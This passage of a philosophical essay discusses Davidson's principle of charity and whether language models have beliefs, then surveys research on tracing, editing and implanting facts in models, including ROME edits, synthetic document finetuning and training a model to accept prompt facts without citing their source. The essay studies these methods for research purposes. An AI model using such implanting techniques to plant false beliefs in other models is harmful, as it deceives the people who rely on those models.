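Davidson came to think "charity" was a poor name for the principle, because it suggests generosity. We can be generous to someone we already understand, for instance by assuming that a rude letter was meant well. But an interpreter who has not yet made any assumption about a speaker's beliefs doesn't understand him at all, so she has nothing to be generous about. If she can't find enough consistency and truth, she has failed to find a speaker at all, even a foolish one. She can later withdraw any one belief she has attributed to him, but on Davidson's account she can't give up the principle, because she would have to use it again to attribute a different belief.

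Davidson had another reason for thinking that false beliefs need many true ones around them. To have a false belief about something, a person must be thinking about that thing, and he held that this takes a great many true beliefs about it. His example was the claim that some ancient people believed the earth was flat. The earth is a large, solid body that circles a hot star, and Davidson asked whether we can be sure that someone who believed none of this was thinking about the earth.

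The example is less convincing than the principle. It seems clear that the ancients were thinking about the earth, because they walked on it and dug in it, whatever they believed about stars. So they probably needed some true beliefs about the earth to think about it, but not the astronomical ones, and it is hard to say how many are enough.

### From agreement to truth

So far the argument concerns only what an interpreter has to assume, and an assumption she has to make could still be false. Lepore and Ludwig, in *Davidson*, find the missing step in what they call Davidson's fundamental assumption, that the radical interpreter's position is the basic one for understanding what belief and meaning are. If so, the only facts about what a speaker believes are those an interpreter could in principle work out from his behaviour and surroundings. Since she can't work out anything without taking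 him to be mostly right, being mostly right is then part of being a speaker.

Someone can accept everything Davidson said about "Gavagai!" and still reject this step. A representationalist will say that what the speaker believes depends on his internal states. An interpreter who can't observe those states may have to assume that the speaker is mostly right in order to get started, but the speaker could still be mostly wrong. Similarly, a detective may have to assume that the witnesses are mostly honest, even if they are not.

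Agreement also does not guarantee truth. An interpreter who uses her own beliefs as a guide will find that the speaker mostly agrees with her, but they might both be wrong. In 1975 Davidson tried to rule this out by imagining an omniscient interpreter, whose beliefs about the world are all true. She would have to interpret the speaker by the same method as anyone else, so she would find that he mostly agreed with her. Since her beliefs are all true, Davidson concluded that most of the speaker's must be true as well.

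Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected in 1985 that this shows only what such an interpreter would find if she existed. Similarly, villagers who would be healthy if a doctor lived in their village may not be healthy now. Davidson could reply that a doctor changes the villagers' health, but an interpreter who only watches and listens doesn't change anyone's beliefs. If she would find most of the speaker's beliefs true, they must therefore be true already.

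This seems a fair answer, but it assumes that the omniscient interpreter's findings would be correct. An omniscient being presumably wouldn't need a method for finding out what people believe, since she would already know, including any massive errors. If she knows everything except what people believe and mean, she does need a method, and we still have to explain why charity must lead her to the right answer. Davidson's fundamental assumption would guarantee that it does, but then the omniscient interpreter adds very little to the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Davidson came to regret the example, which disappears from his later work.

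His better argument, as Eelink (2014) explains in *Davidson on belief, truth, and the sceptic*, starts from the claim that our perceptual beliefs are about whatever typically causes them. If the sight of a rabbit regularly causes someone to form a certain belief, then the belief is that a rabbit is there, and it is false only on the odd occasions when something else causes it. So perceptual beliefs can't all be false, though any one of them can be. This argument doesn't need an omniscient being to get from agreement to truth, because the causes are in the world and not in the interpreter's opinions. A sceptic thinks we might be wrong about everything. Davidson said that anyone who accepts this account can "tell the sceptic to get lost," though he also said that he had not set out to refute scepticism.

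The account has the same difficulty as the frog whose brain state responds to flies and sometimes to bees. Every belief has many causes. Before a man believes that there is a rabbit, light bounces off the rabbit, a pattern forms on his retina and signals travel along a nerve. The account has to explain why his belief is about the rabbit and not the pattern. Davidson answered that a second person is needed. Two people who respond to the same thing, and to each other's responses, pick out the cause they have in common, which is the rabbit and not the pattern on either person's retina. He called this triangulation, by analogy with surveyors, who locate a hilltop by sighting it from two known points and finding where the lines cross. He concluded that a creature that had never communicated with another would have no beliefs, since nothing would determine what they were about.

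Triangulation is controversial, but even if it works, the argument from causes covers only beliefs that the world prompts fairly directly. Many people have probably been right about rabbits, doors and rain while holding mostly false opinions about medicine, history and the gods. To conclude that most of their beliefs overall were true, we would have to count the everyday ones, which seem numerous enough to outnumber almost any collection of such false opinions.

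### Understandable errors, physical facts and knowledge

Several philosophers accept that interpretation needs a principle like charity but think that Davidson chose the wrong one.

Richard Grandy argued in 1973 that an interpreter should attribute a false belief she can understand to a speaker rather than a true one she can't. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of Paul is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. The only man at the party who has a martini is out of sight in the garden, and he is a philosopher. If we wanted to give Paul as many true beliefs as possible, we would take him to be thinking of the man in the garden. But Paul has no idea that this man is there, so it makes far more sense to say that he is wrong about the man in front of him. Under Grandy's "principle of humanity", the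 interpreter should understand the speaker in a way that makes the links between his beliefs, his desires and the world as similar to her own as possible.

Davidson could accept this verdict. Under his principle of correspondence, the interpreter considers what she would believe in the speaker's position and with his history. Lepore and Ludwig describe this as a movement towards Grandy's view. But it makes it harder to conclude that a believer must be mostly right. If the interpreter would have been wrong in the speaker's position, she should take him to be wrong too, and Grandy's principle of humanity doesn't rule out this happening often.

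In a 1974 reply to Davidson, David Lewis gave the interpreter more evidence and more rules. His interpreter knows every fact about a man called Karl as a physical system, including what is going on in his brain. From these facts she has to "solve for the rest": Karl's beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Under Lewis's rules, she should attribute to Karl roughly the beliefs and desires that we would have had if we had lived his life. These should give him good reasons for what he does. He should mostly be truthful in his own language, and its sentences should get their meanings from reasonably simple rules. No rule separately requires his beliefs to be true, so if Karl grew up among people who lied to him, the interpreter should favour giving him the false beliefs that their lies would have produced in us.

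Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour and its surroundings to go on. Chalmers notes that philosophers have gradually moved away from this restriction towards Lewis's approach, and he proposes a version of that approach for AI. The task is to solve for what a network believes and wants, given its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its environment. Lewis admitted that nobody could really carry out his own version of the task, because nobody has the physical facts about a living person. Researchers can have nearly all the computational facts about a neural network, but they lack a complete theory of how such facts determine beliefs.

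Timothy Williamson argues that an interpreter should maximise knowledge rather than true belief. He imagines a man who wrongly thinks he can tell people's life stories from their faces. The man looks at a stranger and forms a series of beliefs about her, all false. By coincidence, they are all true of another woman, whom he has never seen or heard of. An interpreter who maximised true belief would have to say that his beliefs were about the other woman, which is absurd. Williamson explains that the man's beliefs are about the woman in front of him because he can know things about her, such as that she is standing there, while he is in no position to know anything about the other woman.

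Williamson's principle handles the coincidence well. It requires us to judge what someone is in a position to know before we know what they believe, but that is often easy, as it is here. It also keeps more of Davidson's optimism than Grandy's principle does. Whatever a person knows is true, so an interpreter who finds a lot of knowledge will also find many true beliefs.

### Three ways to treat an error

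When someone says something false, an interpreter can reinterpret the statement so that it is true, or she can attribute a false belief to the speaker. If neither works, she can say that the speaker has no belief on the matter. The same choice arises with a language model, and the pattern of errors can decide it, as an invented example shows.

A museum puts a chatbot on its website. A visitor asks it ten questions about four exhibits: a clock, a globe, a loom and a telescope. Four questions ask who made each exhibit, and two ask when the clock and the globe were made. The makers and dates are all different, and the chatbot gets these six right. The other four ask which floor each exhibit is on, and it gets all of them wrong. The museum, like most American buildings, counts the street-level floor as the first. Here are three chatbots that fit this description:

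| Exhibit | Actual floor | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C (asked three times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4, 1, 3 |
| Globe | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5, 2, 4 |
| Loom | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1, 5, 3 |
| Telescope | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2, 4, 1 |

Chatbot A's floor numbers are always one too low. When the visitor asks how many flights of stairs to climb from the street, it correctly answers one for the clock, two for the globe and so on. It also says the ticket desk, which is at street level, is on the "ground floor". The interpreter should conclude that it numbers floors in the British way, so that its "first floor" is one flight up. On this interpretation, all ten answers are true.

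Chatbot B's answers follow no such rule, but they don't change with the visitor's wording, and they are consistent with each other. It says the clock is one floor above the globe, and it sends people who want to see the clock to the top floor. Its answers also match the museum's floor plan from before the collection was rearranged last year.

A determined interpreter could still make the four answers true. She could say that by "clock" the chatbot means the telescope, which is on the fifth floor, by "globe" the loom, by "loom" the clock, and by "telescope" the globe. But then its correct answer about who made the clock would falsely credit the telescope to the clockmaker, and the other five correct answers would become false in the same way, so she would gain four true answers and lose six. It is better to give the words their usual meanings and say that the chatbot has four false beliefs,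 especially as the old floor plan explains them. Grandy would call these understandable errors. Williamson's principle gives the same result, because the chatbot learned about the clock from texts about the clock.

Chatbot C gives a different floor each time. If its directions don't match its answers either, and it agrees with whatever floor the visitor suggests, no single false belief would explain its behavior. The interpreter should then stop attributing beliefs about floors to it. But if its answers about makers and dates stay consistent when the visitor rewords the questions, the interpreter has no reason to stop attributing beliefs about those.

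All three chatbots got six out of ten on the first attempt. For each one, the interpreter had to ask more questions and look at how its errors related to each other and to its other answers. She could not have ruled out, from chatbot A's ten answers alone, that it numbered the floors in the usual way and believed everything was one floor lower than it is.

Davidson accepted that two different interpretations might fit all the possible evidence equally well, so that no further questioning could decide between them. He compared them to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature, and he would say that there is no further fact about which interpretation is right. A chatbot that gave the correct floor most of the time and various other answers otherwise might also have a middling credence in the correct floor, rather than no opinion.

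### Whether charity applies to a language model at all

The chatbot wrote English, and any dictionary explains "fifth floor", so the museum visitor was not really in the position of someone who hears "Gavagai!" for the first time. If we take the meanings of the chatbot's words as given, only its beliefs are unknown, and we can work them out from the sentences it holds true. We then don't need to assume that it is mostly right, and could find that it is mostly wrong.

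Davidson would probably not have accepted this shortcut. He held that interpretation is "domestic as well as foreign", so understanding a neighbour is the same kind of task as understanding a stranger, but with much better information. He also did not think that shared conventions make communication possible. When someone uses the wrong word by accident, we often know exactly what they mean. A dictionary gives us a good first guess at what a speaker means, but the meaning depends on the speaker. So although a chatbot's sentences mean something to us, it is still an open question whether the chatbot means anything by them.

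It can also be hard to tell which sentences a model holds true, whereas Davidson assumed that an interpreter could usually tell this about a person. A model will write a factual answer, a villain's speech or a deliberately bad exam paper, depending on the request. The request usually makes it clear enough which one it is writing, but whether the model holds even the factual answer true is part of what is in dispute. The interpreter's basic evidence is therefore less secure than it is for people.

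Davidson himself had a different reason for doubt. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by having someone exchange typed messages with it and with a person, and try to tell which was which. In a 1990 essay, Davidson argued that no such conversation could establish that a machine thinks, because the test hides too many outward facts, namely the connections between the machine's words and the things they are supposed to be about. He did not object to the test's looking only at outward behaviour.

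He granted that if a machine gives sensible answers in good English, somebody's thought must be responsible, but it may be the programmer's. A person who understands English could have set up the machine to produce strings of words that make sense to other people, without the machine meaning anything by them. To find out whether the machine means anything, the interrogator would have to see it in the world and check, for instance, whether it responds to dogs when it uses the word "dog".

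Even that would not be enough, because Davidson thought meaning also depends on history. He imagined a person who has only ever met "cogs", creatures that look exactly like dogs but aren't. When this person sees a dog and says "That's a dog", he is mistaken, because his word "dog" means cog. A computer that has never come across dogs or cogs, and has no memory of them, can't mean dog by "dog", and Davidson saw no reason to think it means anything.

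Davidson applied the same standard to an imagined perfect copy of himself, which lightning creates from a dead tree in a swamp. This "Swampman" greets Davidson's friends and seems to speak English, but according to Davidson he has no thoughts, because he has no past dealings with anything. Many people find this hard to believe, since if Swampman walks to the fridge and gets a beer, it seems perverse to deny that he thinks there is beer in the fridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that Davidson never developed the example and that it has received far more attention than it deserves. But his requirement that thoughts have a history doesn't depend on the example.

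Davidson also held that having one belief requires having a great many others, which is much less of a problem for current models. He considered a computer that can tell us that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30. He argued that it doesn't know this, because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. The computers he had in mind clearly failed this test. A language model can explain what a flight is, find Turin relative to Milan and say what day comes after Tuesday, so if it lacks beliefs, the reason is not that it has only isolated pieces of information.

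**Can text supply the causal connection?** Davidson wrote that nothing can have a thought about stars, squid or sawdust unless the thought "somehow traces back causally" to samples of them. The word "somehow" allows many kinds of causal route. Squid caused people to write about squid, and their writing shaped a language model's weights, so what the model produces about squid traces back to squid.

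People rely on connections like this all the time. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that many people know of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms about numbers, which Richard Dedekind actually discovered. These people still have a false belief about Peano, rather than a true one about Dedekind, because they got the name through a chain of speakers going back to people who knew Peano. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have argued that a language model's words can refer to things in the same way, since the model gets them from a community of speakers who already use them to refer.

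Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, attacks the requirement itself. He agrees that some thoughts depend on a causal connection. John can think about Bob partly because he has had dealings with Bob, and John's exact double, who has met only Bob's double, thinks about Bob's double instead. In Kuczynski's view, this shows only that some thoughts need particular causal connections, not that a being must have such connections to be rational at all.

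Davidson could accept the Peano example, because he said only that content comes directly from causes in the most basic cases. He would reply that people who get "Peano" from a book already have thousands of words, such as "man" and "book", that they connected with the world for themselves. A model trained only on text got all its words from others. So the disagreement is about whether all of a system's connections to the world can be indirect, or whether some have to be direct before the others can work. Kripke's example doesn't settle this, because everyone in it can perceive the world directly.

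Strictly applied, the argument from causes might imply that a text-only model has beliefs only about text, because text is the regular cause of its responses. "The clock is on the fifth floor" might then express the belief that texts put the clock on the fifth floor. Chatbot B's four false answers would become four true beliefs about an old floor plan, which would satisfy the principle of charity but wouldn't help a visitor. We don't say that people have beliefs only about patterns on their retinas, so there must be some way to connect a belief to something beyond its nearest cause. Davidson's way was triangulation, but that needs two parties who can respond to the same object and observe each other doing so, which a typed conversation about an absent clock doesn't allow.

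Models that take in photographs or control robots come closer to what Davidson required. An interpreter can show such a model a clock, move it and see whether the model's answers change. Davidson also believed that thought comes in degrees, as in a growing child. He held that the physical differences between a machine and a person would matter only if they interfered with this kind of exchange.

### True answers without beliefs

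Davidson's argument supports the claim that if a model has beliefs, most of them are true. This is easily confused with the claim that a model has beliefs because most of its answers are true, which the argument does not support.

For Davidson, being mostly right is necessary but not sufficient for having beliefs. A good railway timetable is almost entirely true but has no beliefs. Davidson denied that the flight computer in his example knew when the plane left, even though it might never give a wrong departure time. A language model that answered every question correctly would meet one of his conditions, but it would also have to be consistent, have desires as well as beliefs, act on them in ways that make sense, and have the right connections to the world.

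If Davidson is right, a system whose beliefs would have to be mostly false has no beliefs. But it is hard to show that a model is such a system. A model that gets seventy per cent of the questions on a test wrong may have been asked obscure questions, and to give intelligible wrong answers it may have to be right about thousands of ordinary things that the test didn't cover. A person who fails a chemistry exam still knows what a test tube is and that water is wet. Some of the model's wrong answers may also express no belief at all, like chatbot C's answers about floors, and these don't count as false beliefs.

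Even interpretationists, who think behaviour can be sufficient for belief, judge whether a system has beliefs by how well beliefs and desires explain its behaviour, not by how many of its answers are true. A chatbot that consistently sends people to the wrong floor, for reasons we can trace, may meet that standard better than one that is usually right but fails when someone rewords the question.

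## Experiments that change what a model says about a fact

Ramsey and colleagues trained a tiny network and saw no separate place in its weights for any proposition, but they did not report trying to change just one proposition. Researchers have since tried this on language models. If they can make a model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome without changing its other answers about Rome, Paris and towers, the tower's location is separable in roughly the sense a discrete store requires. Whether they have succeeded depends heavily on what they ask the model afterwards.

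### Tracing a fact through the network

Before changing a fact, it seems sensible to find it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method for this called causal tracing. Suppose the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The researcher runs the model on it in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and gives "Paris" a high probability. The researcher saves all the activations, which form one list of numbers for each token at each layer.
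2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the lists for "Eiffel Tower" before the first layer. The model now has little information about which building the prompt concerns, so the probability of "Paris" drops.
3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the same noise but puts back one saved list, at one token and one layer, and lets the computation continue from there. If "Paris" becomes probable again, that list carried information that the answer depends on.

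Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a chart of where the information matters. In a Space Needle example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 statements through GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Putting back a single list recovered up to 8.7 of those points, with the largest recovery at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name ("Tower", in our example). The lists just before the answer also mattered, as expected, but the importance of the middle layers so early in the sentence was a new finding.

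Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward module, which transforms each token's list separately. At the end of the name, the feed-forward modules accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward modules in the middle layers retrieve facts about the tower as the model processes the tower's name, and that attention later carries "Paris" to the end of the prompt.

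Even if this is right, it identifies a region that the model uses for thousands of facts, without showing where in that region a particular fact is stored. Tracing also works on activations, which last only as long as the run, whereas a standing belief would have to be in the weights.

### Writing "Rome" into one layer

Meng and colleagues therefore tried to change the weights. They treated the feed-forward module as a table of keys and values. The module's first half turns a token's list into another list, the key. The second half multiplies the key by a weight matrix, *W*, to get the value, which the layer adds to the token's list. If the key stands for the Eiffel Tower, the value should carry what the model has learned about the tower, including which city it is in.

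Their method is called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. To find the tower's key, *k*, they put its name after 50 short random texts and average the keys that result. To find the new value, *v*, they search for a list that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the module's output at the end of the name. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower. They then change the matrix once:

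*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

The difference *v* − *Wk* is the gap between the desired value and the value the matrix gives now. *C* summarises which keys usually occur, as estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives exactly *v*, and of all the changes that achieve this, the formula gives the one that disturbs the values of other keys least.

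A toy case shows what can happen to those other keys. Suppose that each key has two numbers and each value has one, which is positive for Paris and negative for Rome. Let *W* be (1, 1), the tower's key (1, 0) and the Louvre's key (0, 1), so that both buildings have the value 1. If we ignore *C*, changing the tower's value to −1 turns *W* into (−1, 1). The Louvre's value is still 1, but the value for the Arc de Triomphe, whose key is (0.6, 0.8), drops from 1.4 to 0.2. If its key were (0.8, 0.6), its value would drop to −0.2, which means Rome.

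In a real model, no number in the matrix is used only for the tower, and the edit may change every number. The edit can still affect mainly one subject if that subject's key differs enough from the others. The fact about the tower's location could then be separable from other facts even though it is spread across the matrix, which is the hidden arrangement that Ramsey and colleagues conceded was possible.

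To see how well this works in practice, Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements. Each comes with reworded prompts, where the new answer should also appear, and prompts about similar subjects, where it should not. They tried 2,000 of the edits on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights:

| Method | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it when the prompt is reworded | Still prefers the true answer for similar subjects |
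|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Ordinary further training | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Further training with a limit on weight changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Ordinary training also changed the answers for most similar subjects. Training with a limit avoided this but often failed when the prompt was reworded. ROME largely avoided both problems. After an edit saying that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, while its answer about the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not change. On their project page, Meng and colleagues describe editing GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model then treated the tower as being in Rome when prompted about travelling to it from Berlin, and suggested places in Rome when asked what was near the tower.

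The scores slightly overstate how often the edits work, because an edit counts as a success whenever "Rome" becomes more probable than "Paris", even if the model would write something else. Still, this was much better evidence for separable facts than anyone had in 1990. The evidence is now several years old, and both models were very small by current standards.

### What the edit leaves unchanged

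Meng and colleagues reported a serious limit of their method, ROME, which edits a fact in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. A model edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome might therefore still recommend it when asked what to see in Paris.

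*But is it really in Rome?*, a post that tested the method mostly on GPT-2, found that the edit mainly changes what the model says in response to particular words. "Cheese" and "fromage" needed separate edits, although they name the same food.

This makes it hard to call the edited item a belief. A sentence and its French translation express the same proposition, so a store of beliefs should need only one entry for both. ROME seems to change something smaller than a belief, something like what the model retrieves when it reads a certain name. Such items may be separable, but they are not what the industrial-strength representationalist needs, which is a unit that the believer can use however a question is asked.

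A person who became convinced that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would also change related beliefs, such as what the Paris skyline looks like and which airport to fly to for a visit to the tower. Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) tested for such "ripple effects" in language models with about 5,000 edits, and found that editing methods often failed to change the related answers consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

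A discrete store could produce the same failure. If someone deletes "The tower is in Paris" from an agent's text file, the line "Book a flight to Paris to see the tower" remains. So these results don't show that the model lacks a discrete store, but they do suggest that the edit changed an answer without giving the model a new belief, because a belief is supposed to be available for drawing conclusions.

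### Finding a fact is different from changing it

Meng and colleagues chose where to edit partly by tracing, and the success of their edits seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the facts were stored. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew, tracing each one and editing it at several layers. If editing works by replacing what a layer stores, it should work best at the layers where tracing locates the fact.

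The tracing result did not predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse where the tracing result was higher. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Tracing also placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the usual editing range of layers 4–9.

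One reason to be careful with the first of these figures is that ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for the location of a fact to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and other measures of success. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where location might seem more likely to matter. Across all these versions, tracing explained at most an extra 3.2 per cent of the variation.

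An edit may work at a layer that doesn't store the fact because every layer adds to the same running list of numbers for each token, so a large enough addition at one layer can probably outweigh what the others contribute. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. They think tracing can still show where the model carries the information when it produces the answer, but that this is a different question from which layer to edit.

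Of the four senses of "localisable", this counts most heavily against storage in a single place. If an editor can insert "Rome" at almost any layer, a successful edit at layer 6 is no evidence that "Paris" was stored there. It counts less against separability, because the edits leave most similar subjects unchanged. But if the edits work by overriding the old fact, they show only that researchers can add a separable item, not that the model already had one. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reports that an edit's simple mathematical form can help investigators identify which layer was edited, so the edit may be an addition that covers the old fact rather than a change to the fact itself.

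### The reversal curse

Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found one-way facts after ordinary training too, so these are not only a side effect of ROME. The researchers made up facts about fictional people and trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, on many rewordings of each. For some facts the name always came first, as in "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", and for others the description always did.

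When a question followed the order of the training text, GPT-3 was right 50.0 per cent of the time for name-first facts and 96.7 per cent for description-first facts. When the question reversed the order, it was right 0.0 and 0.1 per cent of the time, respectively. The correct name was no more probable than a random one, so the model was not close to the answer.

In the second experiment, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the parents of a thousand celebrities, and it could name a parent 79 per cent of the time. This gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave GPT-4 the parent's name from each pair and asked for the child, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him when asked who her son is.

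The first experiment is better evidence about training, because the researchers controlled exactly what text about each person the model was trained on. Nobody can tell how often each pair appeared in each order in GPT-4's training data without seeing that data. People also recall some things, such as the alphabet, more easily in one direction. But a person who had just learned from thirty different sentences who composed *Abyssal Melodies* would hardly ever fail to recall anything when asked in the other direction.

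The model has trouble retrieving the fact, not with the logic. If the prompt says that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, models can easily work out who her son is. Similarly, a printed phone book lists a name and its number in a single entry, but it is easy to find a number from a name and very hard to do the reverse. So the reversal curse doesn't prove that the model lacks a separable entry for the fact.

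GPT-3's failure to reverse the fact is a bigger problem for the view that beliefs are like a map, because anyone who can read a map in one direction can read it in the other. If GPT-3 had added Uriah Hawthorne to anything like a map, it should have scored above zero. A dispositionalist can say that the model partly believes the proposition, because it has some of the right dispositions but not others.

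Tom Cruise's mother is no longer a good test for newer models, because the paper made the example famous and many web pages now discuss it in both directions. Olga Golovneva and colleagues (2024) greatly reduced the problem by training models on reversed text as well as ordinary text. A model that reasons before answering may also be able to work around it by listing some famous people and recalling each one's mother, but this wouldn't show that its memory no longer runs one way. As long as models learn mainly by predicting the next token, we should expect a rare fact that appears in only one order to be hard to retrieve in the other.

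### Implanting facts with invented documents

Another way to change a model's answers is synthetic document finetuning, which means training the model on many documents that take the false fact for granted. The most thorough test is *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which mostly used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

One of the false facts Slocum and colleagues used was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They began with a several-paragraph description of a world where this is true. Other models then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model on the combined set.

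The description has to be long because a single changed fact leaves too much open. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, either the Earth's year has a different length or something else keeps it the same. The documents have to be consistent on such points. This seems very similar to Davidson's claim that nobody can have one belief without many others.

They implanted 24 false facts, in four groups of different plausibility:

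- events after the end of the model's original training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025;
- false versions of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022;
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane;
- egregious errors, such as the inverse cube law.

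For comparison, they also tried the most convincing of 20 prompts and AlphaEdit, a newer editing method in the same family as ROME.

Slocum and colleagues tested generality, meaning whether a model would use the false fact when nobody mentioned it. They asked for practical work, such as code for a smart oven, and asked about consequences, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs. They also asked for rough estimates of quantities several steps removed from the fact, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

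Prompting and invented documents both did well, though they did less well with egregious facts in the practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed. It often changed one aspect of the fact without producing a coherent set of answers, and giving it many more rewordings did not reliably help. The comparison is slightly unfair as a test of AlphaEdit, because such methods work best on short statements with a clear subject and object. Slocum and colleagues had to break each long description into such statements, and the results were often clumsy. But if a method can insert only short, isolated statements, its successes are limited evidence about belief.

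The researchers then tested whether the models would stick to the false fact when challenged. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact. In a third, a second model argued against the false fact over four turns of conversation.

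The prompted models often gave in, and the edited models failed too. The models trained on documents usually held firm, and some tried to persuade the opposing model that it was wrong. Longer reasoning made little difference. A model that began by reasoning from either the false fact or the true one switched to the other at most 10 per cent of the time. The egregious facts were again the exception. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

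Slocum and colleagues also compared the implanted facts with ordinary knowledge, using probes trained on everyday true and false statements. The probes usually classified the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false, whether the implanting was done through prompts or documents. This is some evidence that models internally represent accepted facts in a common way. But models abandoned the prompted facts under pressure, so a lasting belief must require more than this shared representation.

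Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter test on a smaller model, in which they implanted 20 true and 20 false facts and trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. The probes caught most of the false facts but missed all the events from after the model's training data and three of the five false versions of earlier events. In the researchers' view, when a probe fails to catch a false fact, this suggests that the model genuinely believes it. Success is harder to interpret, because the probe may be detecting something else about the invented documents, such as how often they call the fact surprising.

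Models trained only on rewordings of the description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on questions about consequences. If a model simply added an item to a store and then reasoned from it, learning the item should have been enough to answer both kinds of question. The varied documents seem instead to have taught many related habits, some of them directly, which together resemble a belief. A dispositionalist would be comfortable with that explanation, but a defender of a store could answer that variety helps the model retrieve the item in more situations.

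Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that training a model on documents that call a claim false can make it act as though the claim were true. Models trained on documents denying that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the Olympic 100 metres still said that he would beat an amateur runner "by a massive margin", according to the press report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*. Even when the documents supplied the correct information, such as the race's real winner, the average rate of belief across six such claims fell only to 39.9 per cent. A reader who learns from testimony pays attention to whether the author asserts or denies a claim, but this training seems to have strengthened the connection between Sheeran and the gold medal largely regardless of the denial.

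Passing the tests of belief also doesn't guarantee that an implanted belief will have all the effects we expect. In *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), an implanted belief passed tests much like those of Slocum and colleagues but did not have the expected effect on what the model learned from later training. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a partial replication of earlier work on the method, says that models have "more of a collection of belief-like behavioral tendencies" than crisp beliefs. If that is right, the best answer to whether the model *really* believes in hot ovens may be a list of what it says and does about them.

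### Models with a list of facts to consult

Retraining a model for each new fact is slow, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model to accept whatever fact appeared in a special part of its prompt. The training paired thousands of false facts with invented documents that treated them as true. They then tested the model on facts it had never seen, and counted it as believing one only if it acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. A model that wrote "the provided facts say" failed.

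On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model (Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model from Alibaba) to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The model also applied the facts to other tasks and invented supporting details, but it gave up a fact under pressure more easily than a model trained on documents about that fact alone. A further round of training discouraged it from mentioning the prompt. This raised the scores on several tests but made them less trustworthy, since the model may have learned only not to mention where the fact came from.

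Sutradhar and Roger therefore also used a tool that translates activations from the model's middle layers into words, and counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. These words came up often when the original model answered from a false fact. In the trained model, they came up no more often for a false fact than for a true one. If models have an internal mark for claims they reject, the trained model didn't seem to apply it to these false facts.

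The facts themselves are literally in a discrete store, the prompt. An investigator can read the line that states a fact or delete it, and without it the model goes back to roughly its old answers. The weights contain a general tendency to treat such lines as true. If this counts as believing, the belief is split between a separable sentence and machinery that probably isn't separable.

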